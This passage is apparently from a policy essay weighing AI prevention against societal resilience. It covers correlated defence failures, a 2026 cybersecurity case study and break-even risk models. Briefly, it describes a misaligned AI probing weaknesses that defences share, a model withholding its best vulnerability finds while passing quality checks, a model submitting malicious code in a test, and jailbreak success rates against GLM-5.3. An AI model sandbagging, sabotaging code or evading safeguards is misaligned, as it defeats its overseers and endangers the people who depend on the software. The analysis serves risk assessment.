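The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to fail more often in the same situations. Suppose half of all situations are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1 for both systems, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.9. Each system then fails half the time on average. Both fail together 41 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent given by multiplying the averages, because both fail mostly in the hard situations.

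Human programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI systems may do this more, because many of them learn from the same public code. In a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, at least 62 per cent had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Nobody has directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and attack software fail together, and Ghanem calls the claim that they do a hypothesis.

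Automated defences can still be very useful. In the final of a 2025 American government contest, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws without human help. The adviser has to choose what to use alongside them. A second system from a different company may not help much if both companies trained on the same data. Tools that apply fixed rules, or that prove a program correct, fail in different ways from a language model, at least for the kinds of flaw they cover.

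Ghanem also suggests a test that a buyer could demand. The checking system looks for flaws made by the system it will have to check and flaws from an unrelated source, and the tester compares the share it misses in each group. If it misses 30 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, flaws get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two systems failed independently.

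Alignment research faces the same difficulty within the prevention layer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safety techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that these share many weaknesses, including that capability may jump suddenly and that developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. They therefore often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. Adding an independent technique that fails 30 per cent of the time to one that fails 10 per cent of the time reduces the risk that both fail to 3 per cent, while adding a perfect copy of the first leaves it at 10 per cent.

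A misaligned system could also look for weaknesses that several defences share. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count an AI that kills people to stop them interfering among the dangers that can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. They advise keeping emergency plans for power cuts somewhere other than on a computer, and for the same reason at least one layer of defence should work without AI.

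### Buying time, and using it

Limits on access can give defenders time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the staff of power and water companies, build the newest AI into security software before attackers get it, and stockpile protective equipment for an outbreak.

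Toner opposes indefinite nonproliferation as a defence against misuse. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she expects the controls to become more intrusive as powerful models get cheaper. She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until every large landowner was a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of it. But she supports limited delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a capability spreads widely. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier.

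Delay and defence depend on each other. In a hypothetical case, hospitals need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, but the capability will spread in 8, leaving them exposed for 4 months. Delaying the spread by 4 months would close the gap, as would warning the hospitals 4 months earlier or speeding up their preparations. A longer delay would add little protection against this attack. If the hospitals do nothing, the delay only postpones the harm. An adviser who supports limiting access to the capability should therefore ask what defenders will do with the extra time and who is paying them to do it.

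Toner limits this argument to misuse because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer could also disappear if someone found a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She adds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Some of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about wording.

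Bernardi and colleagues add that releasing a model in stages lets its developer see how the first users misuse it, so defenders learn what to prepare for. Resilience can in turn reduce the drawbacks of prevention. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model hinders terrorists, but also students and scientists. A society that could detect and stop outbreaks quickly could more safely leave more of that knowledge in. Similarly, a society that can do without its AI systems for a time can switch them off with less disruption.

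### Brittle controls and irreversible releases

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on nonproliferation makes a society brittle. A stolen and leaked model, a failed alignment technique, or an adversary that learned to train its own system would defeat the controls, which by then might have drawn attention away from defences closer to the victims. Nonproliferation would also hinder safety research, because only researchers at the few permitted companies would have the access they need.

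The brittleness argument is strongest against a government that relies on nonproliferation alone. If someone steals a model, a country that limits access and also secures its hospitals still has the second defence. The concentration argument is harder to answer, because good hospital security does not create more suppliers. But more suppliers do not guarantee more variety, since a hundred companies can build products on the same open-weight model and inherit the same flaw. If the aim is to avoid a single point of failure, an adviser should count independent designs and sources of training data as well as companies.

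Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the centralised way of thinking that nonproliferation encourages. A developer that does not trust its users may leave safety decisions to the model, and may let it read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. Such choices give AI systems more autonomy and more access to people's lives, which would make a misaligned system more dangerous. This is a good reason to avoid those safeguards, but it is not a reason to oppose a limit on chips, because limiting chips gives an AI system no new powers.

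A moratorium creates less of this conflict than nonproliferation does, because it does not leave a few developers with sole control of the dangerous system. It would deny better AI to attackers as well as defenders for as long as it held.

Open release has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It gives good models to hospitals and small security firms that a restricted programme might leave out, and it lets outside researchers examine the models. But release is permanent, so the order of measures matters. A government can restrict a model first and permit its release once defenders have prepared, but if it permits release first, it cannot later give defenders that time to prepare.

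Resilience measures can also conflict with one another. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, lists decentralisation among the common sources of strength because it avoids single points of failure. It also finds that these sources of strength often conflict, so planners have to make trade-offs. AI-based defence is one example, since a hospital that comes to depend on AI for its security is harder to run when the authorities switch that AI off.

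It also finds that these sources of strength often conflict, so planners have to make trade-offs. For example, a hospital that comes to depend on AI-based defence is harder to run when the authorities switch that AI off.

### Does preparing for harm weaken the will to prevent it?

People might use confidence in one approach as an excuse to neglect the other. A minister who has paid for hospital security may feel a moratorium is no longer urgent, and one who has signed a treaty may cut the hospital budget. Economists call the general problem moral hazard, in which people take more risks because something protects them from the consequences.

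Climate policy offers the best evidence, because researchers have long worried that talk of adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) describes two possible effects. Under risk compensation, people who hear about adaptation worry less about climate change, so they support cutting emissions less. Under risk salience, hearing about flood defences or drought-proof farming makes the danger seem more real, so support for cutting emissions rises.

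Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, ran an experiment with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a video that presented cover crops, which protect the soil, as a way to adapt to climate change. Others watched one that presented them as a way to reduce emissions, and a control group saw no video. Among the 369 who gave complete answers, the adaptation video increased support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the emissions video had no significant effect. Neither video changed what the farmers did, judging by their later applications for a cover-crop subsidy.

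*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which tested messages about geoengineering (reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air) on about 340,000 Facebook users. Compared with ordinary climate messages, these mostly neither raised nor lowered support for a large environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme descriptions. Geoengineering is not adaptation, but it raises the same worry because it too offers an apparent alternative to cutting emissions.

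The results look different when people have to divide a fixed sum. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, gave 2,182 Germans 10 euros each to split between cutting emissions and adaptation in Germany. People whose sense of near-term danger to Germany increased gave relatively more to adaptation, mainly because of older participants. A stronger sense of long-term global danger led participants, mainly younger ones, to shift money towards cutting emissions.

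Hearing about adaptation does not seem to make people value prevention less, but people with a fixed budget have to choose between the two, and vivid, nearby harm affects their choice. The adviser's budget is also fixed, so a cyberattack on a local hospital could shift money from treaty verification to patching, even if nobody had become less worried about superintelligence.

The studies provide less evidence about the people who will decide AI policy. In *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. AI companies pay for some resilience programmes and would bear much of the cost of licensing, so they have a motive to present resilience programmes as a replacement for licensing. An adviser can check for this by seeing whether a company cites its resilience spending when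 it opposes a licensing bill.

### Checking a pair of measures

Whether two measures help or hinder each other can depend on the harm and the adversary, so the adviser should specify both first. Four questions then cover the main ways measures interact.

1. What is the risk with neither measure, with each one alone, and with both? If it is 24 per cent with neither and 12 per cent with either one, two unrelated measures would bring it to 6 per cent together, since each halves what remains. A figure below 6 means that they strengthen each other. Between 6 and 12 they overlap or partly interfere, and above 12 the second measure does harm once the first is in place.
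2. Could one event defeat both? Look for a shared AI model, power supply, supplier or agency.
3. Does either measure change something the other needs, such as time, access to models or the ability to switch systems off? If so, check whether doing them in a different order would help.
4. Do they need the same money, staff or legislative time? Measures that work well together can still be rivals for a budget that covers only one.

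Giving hospitals free AI security tools can conflict with a plan for emergency AI shutdowns, depending on the threat. If the threat is criminals, the two hardly affect each other, because the tools stop break-ins and nobody needs the shutdown. If the threat is a misaligned model that also runs the tools, they conflict, because a shutdown does more harm the more hospitals rely on the tools. The adviser could reduce the conflict by giving the tools only to hospitals that regularly practise working without them.

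## A test in cybersecurity: delayed release and faster patching

Restriction and resilience have been tried together most clearly in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest hacking model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By the autumn anyone could download one. The months since April give some idea of how long an adaptation buffer lasts and what defenders manage to do with it.

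### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several other large technology and security organisations use it. Anthropic judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system. Mythos had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

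Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

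Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and Mythos reported 6,202 vulnerabilities as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094. At that rate, the full 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent of those reported and about 2 per cent of those the scan had probably found.

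Software companies and researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, and maintainers still had much of that time left when these figures were compiled. Some maintainers also patch without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But Anthropic says the low number also reflects a real problem. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code were faster, and used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

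Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. When it expanded the project, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them and getting the patched software into use. A government with money for software security has the same reason to fund maintainers before more scanning.

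Anthropic sells these models and benefits when people think they are powerful. The reviewers' checks and Mozilla's fixes are still good evidence that Mythos found many real flaws. They are much weaker evidence of how many attacks the fixes prevented, because that depends on whether criminals would have found the same flaws.

In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. By November it was offering one underlying model as two products, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The delayed release has become vetted access with no end date. This arrangement works only while the safeguards hold and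 attackers cannot get an equally capable model from somebody else.

### How long the buffer lasted

Another developer, China's Z.ai, released such a model in August, the open-weight GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now reached malicious users. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Z.ai had taken some precautions. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, while a few security partners had access.

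Defenders therefore had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary. In October 2026, Barry estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. In December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the lag in overall ability was about three months.

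Others have measured it too. Epoch AI collects its research on the subject in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
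|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

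Barry's and Raschka's figures differ partly because they measured at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about seven weeks when Barry measured, so its lag on release was closer to five months. The lag on the day of release matters more to defenders, because it is how long they have before an attacker can download the capability.

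The two figures also measure different skills. Epoch AI's figure comes from an index of cybersecurity tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and its GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some models' scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka used an index of general ability, on which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at launch. Yet Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in cybersecurity tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

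Developers can widen or narrow this gap through training. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so leaving the material out removed only a small part of the improvement. Z.ai did the opposite and trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so the buffer can be shorter in cybersecurity than in general capabilities.

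Kimi K3.1 Pro supports an estimate that models anyone can download trail the strongest models in hacking skill by about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the model matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held even though downloadable models have become better at hacking.

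Five months is short compared with the usual timetable for repairs. If Mythos found a flaw on 7 April, the 90 days before the flaw was published ended in early July, and users had about seven weeks to install a patch before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If it found the flaw in mid-June, the 90 days ended in September, when attackers already had GLM-5.3. If the lag were 64 days, it would end before the 90 days did, even for a flaw found on the first day.

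Faster repair can make up for a short buffer. A government can fund it alone, whereas lengthening the buffer depends on developers in other countries. Faster repair also remains useful when the next model arrives.

A patch does not protect users until they receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the period between when a fix is published and when it reaches users, during which attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions tested, each in under two days. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, but the researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Both browsers now update weekly, which may be too slow. The researchers advise developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to send to users, and to shorten the time between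 testing and release. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### What happened as the capability spread

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites were patched. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

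By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation. Five days is short, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months, so this is only modest evidence that the defence worked. Any protection came mostly from resilience. After the leak, site owners could not count on secrecy to give them time, so they relied on quick patches and the ability to limit access temporarily.

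On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models, or used closed models through illicitly resold access. For attackers who buy such access, the buffer can be far shorter than five months. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

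That finding is encouraging about the available defences, though the NCSC may have missed the most skilled attackers. It is weaker evidence of whether organisations use those defences. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That was about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches, but the count does not prove it or show how much damage each one did. If the NCSC's judgement also applies in Japan, most of those organisations could have kept the intruders out with existing measures. An adviser would then achieve more by helping hospitals adopt ordinary precautions than by paying for new ones.

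Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the delay was necessary. A few weeks before the PHP fixes, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a leap in risk. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written on 30 October, he largely keeps to that view but admits he is nervous about it. He expects an expensive change in how the industry handles software, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for it.

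The quiet month is weaker evidence than it looks, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos to repair software. If little went wrong in September, that may be because the delay worked. Nobody knows what would have happened if attackers had gotten Mythos in April at the same time as everyone else, so Anthropic cannot prove its side from these events either. A better test would be to count how many of the flaws that attackers tried to use in the autumn had already been found and patched through Glasswing. If many had been, the delay probably prevented real harm, but if almost none had, Lambert's view would become more plausible.

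A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own systems and those of companies. This view fits the evidence on permanently restricting hacking tools, but it is less persuasive as an argument against a delay of a few months. Anthropic achieved such a delay without a law, and it helped any defender who used it.

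### Weaknesses that an ordinary patch cannot fix

A harder case became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say in their joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

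Correcting a program's code cannot fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected algorithms. The American standards agency NIST has already published suitable replacements in its post-quantum standards, which it designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move to these standards several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

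This delay is meant for a specific task, but it may still be too short. Two rich technology companies that were warned directly expect to need up to seven months, and a hospital that depends on old equipment will probably take longer. Open-weight models usually lag by about three to seven months. That range is only a rough guide, because the models involved have not been released and no outsider has shown that an open-weight model of similar general ability would find the same weaknesses.

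Secrecy may fail sooner. If two companies found the weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could too, and it now knows there is something to find. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Migration also cannot protect past messages. If any of the affected algorithms keep messages secret, someone who has stored intercepted ones may be able to read them later, even if the sender has since adopted a new standard.

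For the adviser, this makes it urgent to fund an inventory of old cryptography in hospitals and power companies. Staff have to find every device and program that uses an affected algorithm before they can replace the algorithm. They can start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm, and they do not need to know how the attack works. Governments had reasons to replace those algorithms before the discovery, because of quantum computers, so replacing them is also a no-regret measure in the strict sense.

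### A misaligned superintelligence would not face the same delay

Delayed release works against criminals because software defenders get the frontier model first. If the model itself is misaligned, it is the adversary, so defenders never have its capabilities before the adversary does. Keeping such a model from the public would not protect the company that built it, and giving it to 50 trusted partners would put it to work on software that everyone else depends on.

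Glasswing's quality checks would also do little to expose such a model. Reviewers found that 90.6 per cent of the serious vulnerabilities they checked were real, but a model could achieve that accuracy and still withhold a few of its best discoveries. To catch this, defenders would need to search with tools that do not share the model's aims, and a superintelligence might find flaws that those tools miss. Present models are not reliable enough for defenders to dismiss the concern. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

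The NCSC's reassurance about good practice depends on the attacks being familiar. The cryptographic discovery shows that an organisation could have followed every standard recommendation in the summer of 2026 and still relied on algorithms with a weakness that no defender had published. AI systems found that weakness during testing, and a superintelligence would probably find others that neither people nor their tools had noticed.

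People who expect alignment to be easy and those who expect it to be hard could both have predicted that fast patching would stop most criminals. The autumn's successes therefore give the adviser little reason to change the 38 per cent estimate that alignment is hard, or to expect resilience to contain a superintelligence. They are more useful for judging the danger from weak misaligned agents, because the same patches would stop them.

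Failures to stop human attackers are better evidence of how society would cope with misaligned AI than successes are. If hospitals cannot keep out criminals who use a downloaded model, they are unlikely to keep out a more capable system that is trying to get in. If breach reports rise as they did in Japan, an adviser should lower the estimate of how well society would contain even a modestly capable misaligned agent. The adviser should first check how many organisations have installed the patches they already have.

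## Comparing the two with numbers

After estimating how hard alignment is, whether prevention would succeed and how well resilience would hold, the adviser still has to combine the estimates. Economists have studied a similar problem since *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972), which separated two ways of dealing with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the chance of the loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives examples from computer security. Firewalls and staff training make a break-in less likely, while backups and recovery plans reduce the damage if one happens.

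Self-protection and self-insurance roughly correspond to prevention and resilience. A moratorium is self-protection and a hospital generator is self-insurance, but patching hospital software is a resilience measure that counts as self-protection, because it makes break-ins less likely. The mismatch matters little if the adviser compares measures by the expected loss they remove. Expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so halving either one halves the expected loss.

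Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the distinction to whole countries. They imagine an island that floods every other year. Six-foot dikes cut this to one year in six, and 15-foot dikes to one year in eleven. The island can also save food in dry years for the next flood. To store 100 pounds between floods, it must save all 100 in its single dry year if it has no dikes, 20 a year with the low dikes, or 10 a year with the high ones.

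Dikes therefore make floods rarer and the stockpile cheaper. Ihori and McGuire show that a government whose departments budget separately will overlook this saving, and so spend too much on stockpiles and too little on dikes. The same could happen if one ministry handled AI treaties and another handled emergency reserves. But the island survives repeated floods, while a country cannot count on a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence, so the size of that one loss matters much more.

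### A break-even probability

A small model can show how the estimates combine. The values in the table are invented, and one unit can stand for a billion dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Probability of hard alignment | To be found |
| L | Expected loss from misalignment if alignment is hard and nobody does anything about it | 1,000 |
| s | Chance that prevention succeeds | 0.2 |
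| e | Share of L that resilience avoids | 0.02 |
| m | Loss from misuse that resilience avoids | 6 |
| c | Cost of prevention, including delayed benefits | 10 |
| k | Cost of resilience | 2 |
| f | Harm done by a failed attempt at prevention | 10 |

L is an expected loss, so it already includes the possibility that a misaligned system does no great damage. For example, a 40 per cent chance of losing 2,500 units gives an L of 1,000. The other two important inputs, s and e, come from judgements the adviser has already made. An s of 0.2 means the adviser gives MIRI's treaty a 20 per cent chance of working if countries adopted it, and a low e means the adviser doubts that society could contain a superintelligence.

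The net value of each approach, compared with doing nothing, is:

Prevention = hsL − c − (1 − s)f

Resilience = heL + m − k

Prevention avoids the whole loss if alignment is hard and the attempt succeeds. It costs c either way, and does harm f if it fails. Resilience avoids a share of the loss if alignment is hard, and it reduces misuse whether alignment is hard or easy. Setting the two values equal and solving for h gives the break-even probability:

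h = (m − k + c + (1 − s)f) / (L(s − e))

The numerator is what the adviser gives up by choosing prevention if alignment is easy. With the values in the table, this is 22 units, made up of 4 units of net benefit from resilience, 10 units of cost and 8 units of expected harm from failure. The denominator is how much more of the misalignment loss prevention avoids than resilience does if alignment is hard, which is 180 units. Dividing 22 by 180 gives a threshold of about 12 per cent. Prevention is worth more if the probability of hard alignment is above this threshold, and resilience is worth more if it is below. The formula works only if s is larger than e. If resilience would avoid as much of the loss as prevention would, and the numerator is positive, prevention is not the better choice at any probability of hard alignment.

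The next table changes one input at a time. The last two columns use the adviser's estimate of a 38 per cent chance that alignment is hard.

| Change | Break-even probability | Value of prevention | Value of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 58 | 12 |
| Resilience avoids 15% of the loss (e = 0.15) | 44% | 58 | 61 |
| Prevention has a 5% chance of success (s = 0.05) | 78% | −0.5 | 12 |
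| The loss is a hundred times larger (L = 100,000) | 0.1% | 7,582 | 764 |

The engineer, the adviser and the campaigner put the probability of hard alignment at 15, 38 and 72 per cent, yet with the original values all three should prefer prevention. If prevention has only a 5 per cent chance of success, all three should prefer resilience. Their disagreement about alignment affects the choice only in the second row, where the campaigner should choose prevention and the other two resilience. Agreeing on how hard alignment is may therefore not change which policy people should choose, and they may still want different policies because they differ about s or e.

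### How large is the loss?

The last row of the table is the most troubling because nobody knows whether L should be 1,000 or 100,000, and the choice can matter more than everything else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, suggests one way to estimate L. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the lives of roughly 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so L, measured in billions of dollars, would be 3.4 million. The break-even probability would then fall to about 0.004 per cent, even without counting people in other countries or future generations.

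*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares a world with transformative AI to one without it and gets a similarly tiny number. Under one set of assumptions, a government that cared about everyone's welfare would accept at most about a 0.0028 per cent risk of immediate extinction from misalignment.

Such figures are biased towards prevention unless the other inputs grow too. If L counts lives lost to misaligned AI, then c should count lives lost because a halt delayed new medicines, and an adviser should be suspicious of any calculation that values the delay only in money. Jones mentions his earlier result that fairly large risks of extinction were worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Suppose L is 100,000 but the cost of prevention and the harm of a failed attempt are each 1,000 instead of 10. The break-even probability is then 10 per cent, close to where it started.

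### Dividing a budget

The formula compares two complete programmes, but an adviser can usually fund part of each. Jones calculates how much to spend in total. In a simplified version of the calculation, spending on existential risk as a share of consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending (0.01) multiplied by the size of the risk (1 per cent) and the value people place on the rest of their lives (180 years' worth of consumption). These cautious figures give 1.8 per cent.

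In Jones's full model, spending has diminishing returns because each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable risk, and so a smaller amount. The best level of spending in the main case is 15.8 per cent of GDP. Spending nothing is best only in some cases, mostly when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Jones does not divide the spending between prevention and resilience.

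Diminishing returns are also the reason to divide the budget. Suppose the adviser has five units to spend. The first unit spent on prevention raises its chance of success by 8 percentage points, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before. The first unit spent on resilience avoids 2 per cent of the misalignment loss and 12 units of loss from misuse, and these gains also halve with each further unit. L is again 1,000, and for now a failed attempt at prevention does no harm. The table shows what each unit would achieve according to each of the three observers.

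| | Engineer (h = 15%) | Adviser (h = 38%) | Campaigner (h = 72%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit of prevention | 12.0 | 30.4 | 57.6 |
| Second unit of prevention | 6.0 | 15.2 | 28.8 |
| Third unit of prevention | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.4 |
| First unit of resilience | 15.0 | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| Second unit of resilience | 7.5 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| Third unit of resilience | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Best use of five units | 2 on prevention, 3 on resilience | 3 on prevention, 2 on resilience | 3 on prevention, 2 on resilience |

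Each observer should put the next unit where it adds the most benefit. The adviser's first unit goes to prevention, but the second should go to resilience, where it would gain 19.6 rather than the 15.2 it would gain in prevention. The campaigner thinks hard alignment is almost five times as likely as the engineer does, yet their allocations differ by only one unit.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes the same point about AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but asks where extra effort would do the most good. These policies concentrate on tests and limits on release, and barely cover how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if those failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where each company, operator and government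 would file its plans in advance. Work that almost nobody has started may well achieve a lot for the money, even if most of the budget should go elsewhere.

It can be better to spend all the money on either prevention or resilience if a failed attempt at prevention does a fixed amount of harm, however little was spent on it. If that harm were 20 units, the engineer's two units of prevention would bring 18 units of benefit and an 88 per cent chance of the harm, for a net gain of 0.4. Spending those two units on resilience instead would bring 2.8, so the engineer should spend nothing on prevention. Splitting the money can also be worse because some measures do not work unless they are carried out in full. For example, an inspectorate that can visit only half of the world's large data centres may deter nobody.

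The remaining cause is the way a government states its goal. Chong studies Value-at-Risk, a common financial measure of the loss that has at most a stated chance, such as 5 per cent, of being exceeded. Once the chance of a disaster falls below 5 per cent, the disaster no longer affects the measure, however bad it would be. Chong shows that someone who wants to minimise Value-at-Risk should either do nothing, lower only the chance of the loss, or lower only its size. Someone who instead wants to minimise the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, a related measure, may do best by lowering both. A minister who promises only to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 per cent therefore gives officials no reason to limit the damage once they have met the target.

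### What the model leaves out

In the model, only resilience reduces misuse, but a moratorium would also keep more capable tools from criminals. If a successful moratorium avoided 20 units of misuse, a 20 per cent chance of success would make prevention worth 4 more units, and the original break-even would fall from 12 to 10 per cent. The correction would be larger for someone who worries mainly about engineered pathogens.

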